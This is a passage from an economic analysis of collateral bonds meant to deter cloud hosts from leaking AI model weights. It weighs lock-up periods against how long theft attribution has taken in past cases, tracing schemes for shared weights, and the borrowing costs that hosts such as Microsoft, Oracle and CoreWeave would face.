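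Bittensor's example of a dishonest trader shows what happens when a deposit is too small. The trader collects 80 TAO in rewards by selling predictions that look good until they fail badly. If it loses the whole 10 TAO fee at the start, it keeps 70. Bittensor suggests instead locking 9 of the 10 TAO and releasing 0.2 for each TAO earned. But the entire deposit is free once the trader has earned 45 TAO, so it keeps 79 rather than 70. The trader loses money only if validators catch it before it has earned about 8.3 TAO. A host could do even better, because it can copy the weights on its first day and then serve customers perfectly until it has its deposit back.

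## How long the bond must stay locked

A host that copies the weights on its last day of hosting will get its money back unless the bond stays locked for some time afterwards, called the lock-up tail, T. Before the tail ends, someone has to discover the leak, investigators have to identify the host responsible, and a court or panel has to reach a finding that lets the owner take the bond.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

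Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, publishes yearly figures on how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. Google Cloud attributes the rise to some intruders who stay hidden longer, often in network equipment that security software doesn't monitor.

The overall median is a poor guide to the theft of model weights because it includes extortionists, who soon make themselves known. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. Intruders using a tool called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days.

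A dishonest host is probably harder to notice than any of these, because it is authorised to use its own machines and needs only a short time to copy the file. Kutscher reports that even in ordinary break-ins, organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52 per cent of cases. A model's owner has less evidence to work with, because the suspect runs the machines and keeps the records.

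### Three thefts from start to finish

Russian intelligence hid malicious code in SolarWinds' network management software and used it to enter several American government agencies. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, dates the original break-in to as early as January 2019. The attack on customers began in February 2020, according to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*, and the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems that June. The security firm FireEye alerted SolarWinds six months later. TechTarget reports that the American government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021. Investigators had still not determined when or how the attackers first got in.

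In the Microsoft case, Chinese hackers used a stolen signing key to forge the digital passes that open email accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the State Department noticed the intrusion a month after the hackers first opened the accounts. It was warned by an alert it had written itself, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. But the hackers may have had the key for much longer. The same group had been inside Microsoft's network between April and August 2021, and Microsoft believes, without specific evidence, that the two intrusions are connected.

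Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, stole documents about the company's AI supercomputers. He evaded Google's safeguards by copying text into a note-taking app, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, but Ding explained it away (Dark Reading's *Google Engineer Steals AI Trade Secrets for Chinese Companies*). He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of a Chinese company, and then searched his network history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

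| | SolarWinds | Microsoft signing key | Google trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or break-in begins | January 2019 | Perhaps April to August 2021 | 21 May 2022 |
| Discovery | 12 December 2020 | 15 June 2023 | 29 December 2023 |
| Culprit publicly named | April 2021 | 11 July 2023 | March 2024 |
| Finding | No known trial | Official review, 20 March 2024 | Guilty verdict, 29 January 2026 |
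| Start to discovery | 23 months | 22 to 26 months | 19 months |
| Discovery to naming | 4 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| Naming to finding | None | 8 months | 23 months |

Ding's case continued after the verdict. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced convictions on seven counts of espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but upheld the others (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). Ding was sentenced to one year less a day in prison (Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026)). He was still appealing in October, more than four years after the first upload (MLex's *Former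 Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

A bond contract can avoid part of this delay. It should require proof that the host leaked the weights, but not proof of who benefited. It should also let the owner freeze the bond by presenting a well-supported claim before the tail ends, so that the panel has time to decide. Google discovered the thefts 8 months after the last upload in the original indictment, and the verdict came 33 months after that upload. A 10-month tail would have been long enough with a freeze, but without one the bond would have been released 23 months before the verdict. Freezing the bond hurts an innocent host, so the panel would need to be able to dismiss weak claims quickly.

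### Leaks that nobody finds

All three cases understate the delay, because they include only leaks that someone discovered. Suppose ten hosts leak weights and investigators find four of the leaks, after 2, 6, 12 and 20 months. The known delays average 10 months, but the other six leaks are never discovered. Recent leaks bias the figures further, because nobody could have recorded a three-year delay by December 2026 for a theft in 2025.

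The thieves in these cases also acted in ways that exposed them. The hackers with the Microsoft key used it on a customer that was watching for intrusions, and Ding advertised his company to investors. A state that runs stolen weights on a closed network avoids both kinds of exposure.

Evidence also disappears over time. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier than the records show, because Microsoft kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. Kutscher warns that victims who keep the usual 90 days of logs cannot tell how a long-term intruder got in, and GAO found that uneven record-keeping at federal agencies limited the evidence on SolarWinds. A bond that stays locked for more than a year is of little use if the logs are deleted after three months. The contract should require the host to send its logs to a third party that will keep them, unaltered, until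 the bond is released.

### Why a stolen copy does not name the host

Publicly naming a culprit took at most four months in the three cases, but bond disputes could take much longer. Investigators of the SolarWinds and Microsoft intrusions named a foreign attacker without establishing how that attacker got in. A bond dispute would have to settle how the weights were taken, because a host that sold them should lose its bond, but perhaps not one that suffered a break-in.

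Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key had escaped, including an insider who stole it when it was created. Nine months later it was still working through them. In September 2023 it had said publicly that the hackers had probably found the key in a file left by a system crash. It soon realised it had no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. A panel that had to rule within six months might have relied on an explanation that Microsoft no longer believed.

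Splitting a model among hosts makes theft harder to attribute. If any three of five hosts can rebuild the weights, 16 coalitions could have done so, and each would have produced the same file, so the file can't be used to tell which coalition it was.

Traceable secret sharing, which Goyal, Song and Srinivasan introduced in 2021, identifies hosts that sell their shares when the shares sold are too few to rebuild the secret. In the earlier example, any two of three hosts can recover the number 42, and host A holds 5, B holds 65 and C holds 28. Suppose one host sells a program that contains its share and asks the buyer to enter one more. An investigator with B's share enters 65 and gets 42, then enters 66. The answer falls by 1 to 41 if the program contains A's share and rises by 3 to 45 if it contains C's, because 66 defines a different line with each share. In 2024 Dan Boneh, Aditi Partap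 and Lior Rotem published practical versions in which each share is only twice as large as the secret.

This test fails once enough hosts collude. They can sell the number 42 itself, which contains no trace of the shares.

The same three cryptographers developed threshold traitor tracing for larger coalitions, in which k or more members sell a decoder, a program that opens encrypted messages. The investigator sends the decoder specially made messages that only some members' keys can open, and uses its failures to identify at least one of the sellers. Lin and colleagues had this method in mind when they allowed for fines that depend on tracing. It suits a blockchain, where new encrypted transactions keep arriving and the buyer has to keep using the decoder. But a buyer of weights needs only one file, which the hosts can decrypt themselves and hand over, leaving no decoder to test.

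Traitor tracing would work on weights only if they stayed encrypted wherever a host could copy them. Chips that decrypt the model internally and do not export it could make this possible. A coalition could then sell only the means to unlock the model, which investigators could test as a decoder if they obtained it. But a coalition that broke open the chips would again have an untraceable file.

The owner could instead give each possible trio of hosts a different copy. Five hosts form ten trios, so the owner would make ten copies with slightly different hidden marks. The key to each copy would be split among its three hosts, and all three would be needed to open it. A leaked copy would then point to three hosts. But four colluding hosts could open four copies, compare them and try to remove the marks, and a buyer might erase the marks by retraining the model. Investigators would also need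 access to the stolen copy, which an intelligence agency would not give them.

### Choosing the tail

A longer tail gives investigators more time, so the bond can be smaller, but the money stays locked for longer. Let F(T) be the chance that they attribute a leak within T months of the end of hosting. For a leak on the last day, F(T) is the attribution probability p in the earlier formulas, so the bond has to be proportional to 1 / F(T). The host locks it up for the hosting period L plus the tail T. The owner should therefore choose the tail that minimises

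(L + T) / F(T).

Assume first that a leak is equally likely to come to light in any month. The delay then follows an exponential distribution, and if the average is m months,

F(T) = 1 − e^(−T/m).

Setting the derivative of (L + T) / F(T) to zero gives the condition for the best tail:

e^(T/m) = 1 + (L + T) / m.

Six months is a reasonable hosting period, since a flagship model's sales stay at their peak for about two quarters. The evidence supports an estimate of 12 months for the average delay between a theft and a claim on the bond. Mandiant's median time to discover espionage is 122 days, which implies an average of almost six months if discovery times follow an exponential distribution. Naming the thief would take another four months, as in the SolarWinds case, and preparing a claim would take two, roughly the time between Google's discovery and Ding's indictment.

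With L = 6 and m = 12, the condition becomes e^(T/12) = 1.5 + T/12. At T = 10, the left side is 2.30 and the right side is 2.33. At T = 11, the left side is 2.50 and the right side is 2.42. The two sides are equal at about 10.3 months.

| Tail, in months | Chance of attribution in time | Bond, as a multiple of the gain (V) | Months locked | Bond × months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 4.5 | 9 | 40.7 |
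| 6 | 39% | 2.5 | 12 | 30.5 |
| 10 | 57% | 1.8 | 16 | 28.3 |
| 15 | 71% | 1.4 | 21 | 29.4 |
| 24 | 86% | 1.2 | 30 | 34.7 |

Any tail between 7 and 15 months costs at most about 4 per cent more than the cheapest one. A host that struggles to raise capital should therefore prefer 15 months to 10, because the longer tail reduces its bond by a fifth.

The table assumes that investigators eventually attribute every leak. If they attribute only a fraction, the bond rises accordingly but the best tail stays the same. Earlier sections used an attribution probability of one in four. That requires about 43 per cent of leaks to be attributed eventually, with 58 per cent of those attributed within the 10.3 months.

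A slower average makes the tail longer and the bond larger:

| Average delay | Best tail | Bond, as a multiple of V | Bond × months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.9 months | 1.5 | 18.9 |
| 12 months | 10.3 months | 1.7 | 28.3 |
| 24 months | 15.2 months | 2.1 | 45.2 |
| 36 months | 19.0 months | 2.4 | 61.0 |

The best tail grows more slowly than the delay, because it eventually becomes cheaper to accept a lower chance of attribution and require a larger bond. Discovery alone took about two years in the three cases, so the 24-month row may be more realistic than the 12-month row. But three famous cases are not a representative sample, and the investigators had no contractual right to inspect anyone's logs, which might have sped up discovery.

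The exponential curve overstates how well short tails deter theft, because it allows for attribution on the first day, whereas discovery, naming and preparing a claim each take time. The error is large if the contract has no freeze clause. Suppose a finding takes two years after a claim, roughly the time between Google's discovery of the theft and the verdict, and the bond has to stay locked throughout. In the first 24 months of the tail, a host then cannot lose its bond over a leak. The best tail becomes about 44 months, and the bond multiplied by the months locked rises from 28.3 to 61.6. A freeze clause therefore more than halves the cost of deterrence in this example.

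A late penalty also deters slightly less than an early one, which Lin and colleagues' tracing formula accounts for by discounting. If a host discounts the future by 1 per cent a month, the deterrent effect of a 10-month tail falls by about 4 per cent.

### When the weights lose value

The best tail of 10.3 months assumes that a copy is worth as much on the last day of hosting as on the first, but weights lose value quickly. If the cost of matching a model falls nearly fourfold each year, as estimated earlier, the gain from theft would halve during six months of hosting.

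A leak on the first day then becomes the greater temptation, although investigators have the whole hosting period plus the tail to trace it. The owner needs a bond large enough for both dates. With an average delay of 12 months, the cheapest tail is about 4 months:

- For a first-day leak, the chance of attribution within 10 months is 57 per cent, so the bond has to be V / 0.57, or 1.8V.
- For a last-day leak, the chance within 4 months is 28 per cent, but the gain is only V / 2. The bond again has to be 1.8V.

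The bond multiplied by the months locked is then 17.7, well below 28.3. Even if the average delay is 24 months, the cheapest tail is only about 5 months.

An owner who is unsure how fast the weights lose value should choose a 10-month tail. If the value halves, the longer tail costs about a quarter more than necessary. If it doesn't, a host with a 4-month tail and a bond of 1.8V can profit from leaking the weights on the last day, and deterring that would take a bond of 3.5V.

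A host could also keep a hidden copy and sell it after the bond is released. No owner can prove that a host has deleted a file, so the tail has to last until the weights are no longer worth much. After 6 months of hosting and a 10-month tail, a model is 16 months old. Free models have recently caught up with closed ones within about seven months, even in hacking ability. If that continues, few buyers would pay much for a copy that old. If developers stopped publishing free models, falling training costs alone would still leave a $2.5 billion model worth about $400 million, and the host could sell it without risking its bond.

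### Bonds for successive models

A host that receives one model after another has several bonds locked at once:

number of overlapping bonds = (L + T) / months between releases.

Recent versions of Anthropic's Opus have each stayed the newest for about four months, so with a 16-month lock-up, an average of four bonds overlap. If the average delay is 24 months, the lock-up grows to 21 months and the average number of overlapping bonds rises to more than five. With a 4-month tail, the average would be two and a half.

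Overlapping bonds greatly increase what each host has to raise. At the middle value of $2.5 billion and a one-in-four chance of attribution, each of five hosts posts $3.3 billion per model, or $13.3 billion for four, and the five together lock up $67 billion. If V does not fall between releases, each new bond replaces the one that has just come free, so these amounts stay tied up as long as the hosting relationship lasts.

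One standing bond covering all four models could be much smaller than four separate bonds combined, for the same reason that a bond shared by several developers can be. If each of the four leaks has an independent one-in-four chance of being traced, and the host loses the entire bond if any one leak is proven, a bond of $4.9 billion is enough. That is less than 1.5 times the bond needed for a single model.

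But if a single discovery would expose all four leaks, the host again needs $13.3 billion in collateral. The right amount probably lies in between. An owner could reduce it by investigating past models whenever it finds evidence about a current one, and by dropping any strongly suspected host before the next release.

### Why restaking withdrawals are too quick

Restaking protocols let depositors withdraw far sooner than a bond on weights would allow. EigenLayer set a 14-day wait for withdrawals when it introduced slashing in April 2025. That is long enough for offences that a program can detect within minutes, and depositors value being able to withdraw quickly.

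If attributing a leak takes 12 months on average, the chance of doing so within 14 days is less than 4 per cent, and within two months it is still only 15 per cent. A bond locked for 14 days would therefore have to be about 27 times the gain from theft, compared with 1.8 times for one locked for 10 months. Each of five hosts sharing a $2.5 billion model would have to post $22 billion instead of $1.5 billion, even if investigators would eventually trace every leak to all three culprits.

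A model's owner could require depositors to lock their tokens in a separate contract for 16 months. The contract would also need a way to freeze the tokens when the owner files a claim. Depositors would expect payment for giving up the quick exit that distinguishes restaking from an ordinary long-term guarantee.

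## What locked capital costs, and who pays

A host that posts Treasury bills (short-term loans to the US government) as its bond still collects the interest on them. It loses the difference between that interest and what it pays for its own funds:

carrying cost = B × (host's cost of funds − return on the locked assets) × (L + T),

with both rates per year and the lock-up, L + T, in years. Suppose a single host posts $8 billion, the bond for weights worth $400 million to a thief when investigators trace one leak in twenty. If the locked assets earn 4 per cent, the bond costs $240 million a year for a host that borrows at 7 per cent and $800 million for one that borrows at 14 per cent.

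### What hosts pay to borrow

Treasury bills sold in late November 2026 yield about 4.1 per cent (东方财富网, *美国四周国库券中标收益率4.115% 美国八周国库券中标收益率4.120%*, 2026). Microsoft, which has the highest credit rating, sold five-year notes at 5.20 per cent on 29 October (Atkins, *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*, 2026). Four days later Oracle, which one agency rates at the lowest level of investment grade, paid 7.0 per cent on notes due in 2029 and 7.45 per cent on those due in 2031 (EconoTimes, *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes*, 2026).

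CoreWeave pays much less to borrow with collateral than without it. 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026) reports that it completed a $4.35 billion secured loan in early December at 3 percentage points over the benchmark rate. The banks had first proposed a slightly higher margin and a yield of at least 7.6 per cent, so the final yield is about 7.4 per cent. CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2032 yielded about 16 per cent at the time, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026).

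| Borrower | Interest rate | Gap over Treasury bills | $8 billion bond, per year | $3.3 billion bond, for 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 5.2% | 1.1 points | $88 million | $49 million |
| Oracle | 7.0% | 2.9 points | $232 million | $129 million |
| CoreWeave, secured | 7.4% | 3.3 points | $264 million | $147 million |
| CoreWeave, unsecured | 16% | 11.9 points | $952 million | $529 million |

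CoreWeave could not use the cheaper loan to fund a bond, because that money must be spent on AI chips. Lenders accepted 7.4 per cent because those chips and a contract with Meta back the loan. Money in a bond earns no rent, and the model's owner has first claim on it, so CoreWeave would have to raise it as unsecured debt. Dina reports that CoreWeave's finance chief expects less than $5 billion of new debt at parent-company level through 2027. A $3.3 billion bond would take up two thirds of that, and an $8 billion bond would exceed it.

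In October, Oracle promised investors that it would raise no more than $20 billion of new money from the markets over its current investment period. It reached that limit the following week by selling $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of notes. It could borrow for a collateral bond only by breaking that promise, so 7 per cent understates what the money is worth to it.

For Microsoft, the table probably overstates the cost. The five-year notes paid only 0.45 points more than five-year Treasuries, and most of the 1.1-point gap exists because long-term rates are higher than short-term ones. If Microsoft borrowed through five-year notes and pledged five-year Treasuries, a $3.3 billion bond would cost about $15 million a year. If it pledged spare Treasury bills it already owned, the bond would cost almost nothing.

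Carrying costs can also change quickly during a contract. CoreWeave sold notes in June at a yield of 9.675 per cent, and by mid-October they yielded about 15 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). If Treasury bills yield a constant 4.1 per cent, the gap between the notes and the bills nearly doubles, from 5.6 percentage points to 10.9. A rise in official interest rates matters much less, because it raises the return on the locked bills as well as the cost of borrowing. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reports that investors fully expect such a rise on 9 December.

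### The cost beside a host's income

Each year, an $8 billion bond would cost Microsoft about as much cash as its operations generate in four hours. At 16 per cent, it would cost CoreWeave $952 million a year, more than its annualised third-quarter operating income of $828 million. CoreWeave forecasts 2026 operating income of $1.275 billion to $1.375 billion, excluding share-based pay, and the bond's annual cost would equal about 70 to 75 per cent of that.

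The hosting contract has to cover this cost, so the contract's size matters as much as the host's income. Meta's contract with CoreWeave is worth up to about $14.2 billion through December 2031 (Ehsan, 2026, *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*), or roughly $2.3 billion a year. At CoreWeave's rate, the $8 billion bond would add 41 per cent to the price of such a contract, and a $3.3 billion bond would add 17 per cent. An average Anthropic agreement is worth $18 billion a year, so the $8 billion bond would add 5 per cent to its price at CoreWeave's rate and half a per cent at Microsoft's.

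These costs are for one model. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the contracts behind another CoreWeave loan last about three years on average. A host that kept $3.3 billion locked for three years plus a 10-month tail would pay $141 million at Microsoft's rate and $1.5 billion at CoreWeave's. If the bonds for four successive models overlapped, both sums would quadruple.

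### Borrowing against the bond itself

CoreWeave's 16 per cent rate includes a large payment for the risk of default. Ehsan reports that the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a more than 70 per cent chance of one within five years. A loan to fund the bond would be less risky, because Treasury bills in escrow keep their value if the host fails. A lender with first claim on whatever comes out of escrow would lose money only if the owner took the bond and the host could not repay the loan. If the lender put the chance of that at 1 per cent a year, it would need about $33 million a year to cover the risk on a $3.3 billion loan. At CoreWeave's unsecured rate, the same bond costs $397 million a year.

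As with a restaking pool, a borrowed bond deters theft only if the host still owes the money after losing the bond. If the host is close to bankruptcy and may be unable to repay, the lender has to judge whether the host will steal. A cautious lender will ask for other collateral, which a financially weak host does not have.

### Letters of credit, surety bonds and guarantees

Banks and insurers sell similar arrangements. In a standby letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the owner when the owner presents certain documents, such as a signed finding by the arbitration panel, and the host promises to repay the bank. A surety bond is a comparable promise by an insurer, but the insurer usually investigates a claim before paying and can raise the host's defences. A letter of credit is therefore faster for the model's owner, while a surety bond better protects an honest host against a false accusation.

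The table compares the options for a $3.3 billion bond. The letter-of-credit fees are based on the assumption that banks charge the host's usual margin over a safe rate. The surety premium is 1 to 3 per cent, a common range.

| Form | Who bears the loss | Cost per year | What limits its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | The host | At least as much as Treasury bills, and more if the account pays less | What the host can raise |
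| Treasury bills | The host | $37 million (Microsoft) to $397 million (CoreWeave) | What the host can raise |
| Letter of credit | The host, or the bank if the host cannot repay | $15 million (Microsoft) to $100 million or more | The bank's capital and its trust in the host |
| Surety bond | The host, or the insurer if the host cannot repay | $33 million to $100 million | The insurer's capital; few go above a few hundred million dollars |
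| Parent company's guarantee | The parent's shareholders | No fee | The parent's unpledged assets |
| Staked cryptocurrency | Mostly the depositors | $167 million at a 5% return | About $4 billion in the largest pool |

The cheaper forms can cost weak hosts more than posting the money directly. In 2024 Donald Trump's lawyers told a New York court that about 30 surety companies had declined to back a bond for a $464 million judgment. They said few sureties would go above $100 million, and that a surety would want cash or similar assets worth about 120 per cent of the judgment, plus a premium of about 2 per cent a year. On those terms a host with a $3.3 billion bond would have to lock up about $4 billion and pay a premium of about $67 million a year.

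Some companies have obtained much larger guarantees. ExxonMobil had a letter of credit of about $5 billion during its appeals over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In 1987 Texaco needed more than $13 billion in security to appeal a judgment won by Pennzoil, another oil company, but could not get it and filed for bankruptcy. A strong company could therefore obtain the $3.3 billion bond. The $16.7 billion bond, for a one-in-twenty chance of tracing, is larger than the sum Texaco failed to raise, though prices have roughly tripled since then.

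Limits on how much a bank or insurer can guarantee alone explain part of the difficulty. American national banks can generally lend no more than 15 per cent of their capital to one borrower without extra collateral, and a letter of credit counts towards that limit. A bank would therefore need $22 billion of capital to issue a $3.3 billion letter alone. For bonds in favour of the federal government, the Treasury limits what a surety can write alone to 10 per cent of its capital and surplus, so a surety would need $33 billion to write a bond of the same size. Several banks or insurers can share a larger guarantee, but each has to accept a risk that none of them has priced before.

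A parent company's guarantee costs nothing to issue and may be enough for a subsidiary of a company like Amazon. But it is only a promise, so its value depends on whether the parent can pay when the owner tries to collect.

### Bonds for restoring coal mines

American coal mining shows how these forms perform over decades. Since 1977, federal law has required a mining company to post a bond before it digs, so that the state can restore the land if the company abandons the site. The regulator sets the bond at what an outside contractor would charge for the restoration. It can release up to 60 per cent of the bond once the company has refilled and regraded the pit. Part of the rest stays locked until new vegetation has survived for at least five years, or ten in dry regions.

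This lock-up period is much longer than any proposed here for weights, and surety companies make it affordable by charging a small percentage of the bond each year. At 1 to 3 per cent, a $100 million bond costs $20 million to $60 million over 20 years. In 2018 the GAO put all coal reclamation guarantees at about $10 billion, roughly three quarters of them surety bonds. That total for the whole industry is less than the $16.7 billion that five hosts would lock up for one model, assuming the middle value and a one-in-four chance of tracing.

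The weakest part of the system was self-bonding, in which a regulator accepts a financially strong company's own promise instead of money. When coal prices fell, three of the largest producers (Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody) filed for bankruptcy within about nine months in 2015 and 2016, with more than $2 billion of these promises between them. Wyoming held $411 million of Alpha's promises and settled for a priority claim of up to $61 million during the bankruptcy. The damage was limited because the mines kept operating and insurers later replaced most of the promises.

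Hosts could fail together in the same way. A glut of AI computing would lower chip rents, the collateral value of chips and the share prices of all the specialist hosts at once, so guarantees from several hosts would give less protection than the same number of independent guarantees. The loss from stolen weights is also harder to estimate than the liability coal regulators were insuring, which they could price from quotations for moving earth.

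### How the cost reaches the developer

To stay in business, a host has to recover the carrying cost from its customers, so the model's developer pays for its own protection. How much it pays depends on the market. When chips are scarce, the price has to be high enough to keep the host with the highest costs in business. If CoreWeave needs an extra $397 million a year for its $3.3 billion bond and Microsoft needs only $37 million, Microsoft can raise its price by almost as much as CoreWeave and keep up to $360 million a year as profit. In a glut, hosts would have to absorb more of the cost.

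The developer could save money by funding the bond itself. Customers paid in advance on 70 per cent of CoreWeave's deals this year, some up to the full contract value (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*). A developer that pays in advance anyway could send $3.3 billion of that money to escrow. For Anthropic, which has the proceeds of its share sale, this would cost far less than CoreWeave's 16 per cent. But on the first day the host has not yet earned the money. If it leaked the weights then, it would lose the payment, but it would no longer have to do the work and could rent its chips to someone else. An advance payment therefore deters theft less than an equal sum of the host's own money, at least until the host has done the work.

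A bond can also make a host's other borrowing more expensive. CoreWeave's lenders rely on payments from its customers, who have to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the service (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*). A clause that lets a model's owner end its contract after a proven leak adds another way for those payments to stop. If lenders charged one more percentage point of interest on a loan the size of the Meta loan, CoreWeave would pay another $44 million a year.

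### Fewer hosts to share the weights

Bonds that cost specialists ten times as much as giants will tend to drive the specialists out. Take the earlier group of three giants and two specialists, with V at $2.5 billion and a one-in-four chance of tracing all the colluders. Any three hosts must have $10 billion at stake between them. If all the giants can borrow at Microsoft's rate and both specialists pay CoreWeave's unsecured rate, the yearly costs are:

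| Arrangement | Total locked | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal bonds of $3.3 billion | $16.7 billion | $903 million |
| Giants post $9 billion each, specialists $500 million | $28 billion | $416 million |
| Giants post $10 billion each, specialists nothing | $30 billion | $330 million |
| Three giants only, any two of which can rebuild the model; $5 billion each | $15 billion | $165 million |

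The cheapest way to keep five hosts locks up the most money, but all of it comes from large companies that can borrow at low interest rates. The two specialists need not post bonds because any group of three hosts includes at least one large company. This arrangement works only if investigators trace the leak to the large company, since no one loses a bond if they catch only the specialists.

Dropping the specialists halves the cost again. But a buyer then has to corrupt two companies instead of three, and an outage at two of them would leave the remaining share useless. An owner that looks only at carrying costs will therefore choose fewer hosts, which undoes part of the benefit of splitting the model. Keeping the specialists costs an extra $165 million a year when they post no bond. Whether requiring a third conspirator is worth that much depends on how independent the specialists are,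 and a company that gets most of its revenue from one or two giant customers may not be very independent.

### Spending the money on security

Some of this money would do more good if the owner spent it on catching thieves. Raising the chance of tracing a leak from one in twenty to one in four cuts the total for five equal bonds by four fifths, which saves $733 million a year even at Microsoft's rate. If a security engineer costs $500,000 a year, that would pay for more than 1,400 of them. Raising the chance further, from one in four to one in two, saves only another $92 million a year, because the bonds are already much smaller.

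Nobody has shown that spending any sum would raise the chance of tracing a secret sale to 25%. Because the host runs the machines, much ordinary security spending would go through the company the owner is trying to watch. Safeguards that the host cannot switch off are more promising, such as external log storage and chips that keep the decrypted model inside. They would also help against hackers and rogue employees, whom a bond hardly deters.

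Spending on security cannot fully replace a bond, because monitoring does not deter a host that has nothing to lose if caught. A host with a large business at stake already wants to avoid being caught, so the owner should probably spend any additional money for that host on tracing.

An owner can also compare a bond's cost with the loss it might prevent. Over 16 months, five equal bonds cost $244 million if every host borrows at Microsoft's rate, and $1.2 billion if two of them borrow at CoreWeave's. Suppose a leak would cost the owner $3.4 billion, the earlier figure for a 10 per cent price cut lasting two quarters. To be worth buying, the bonds would then have to lower the chance of a leak by at least 7 percentage points per model at the lower cost, or 35 at the higher. It is hard to believe that established hosts are 35 per cent likely to sell a client's model, though an owner who counts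 harm to national security would accept a much smaller reduction.
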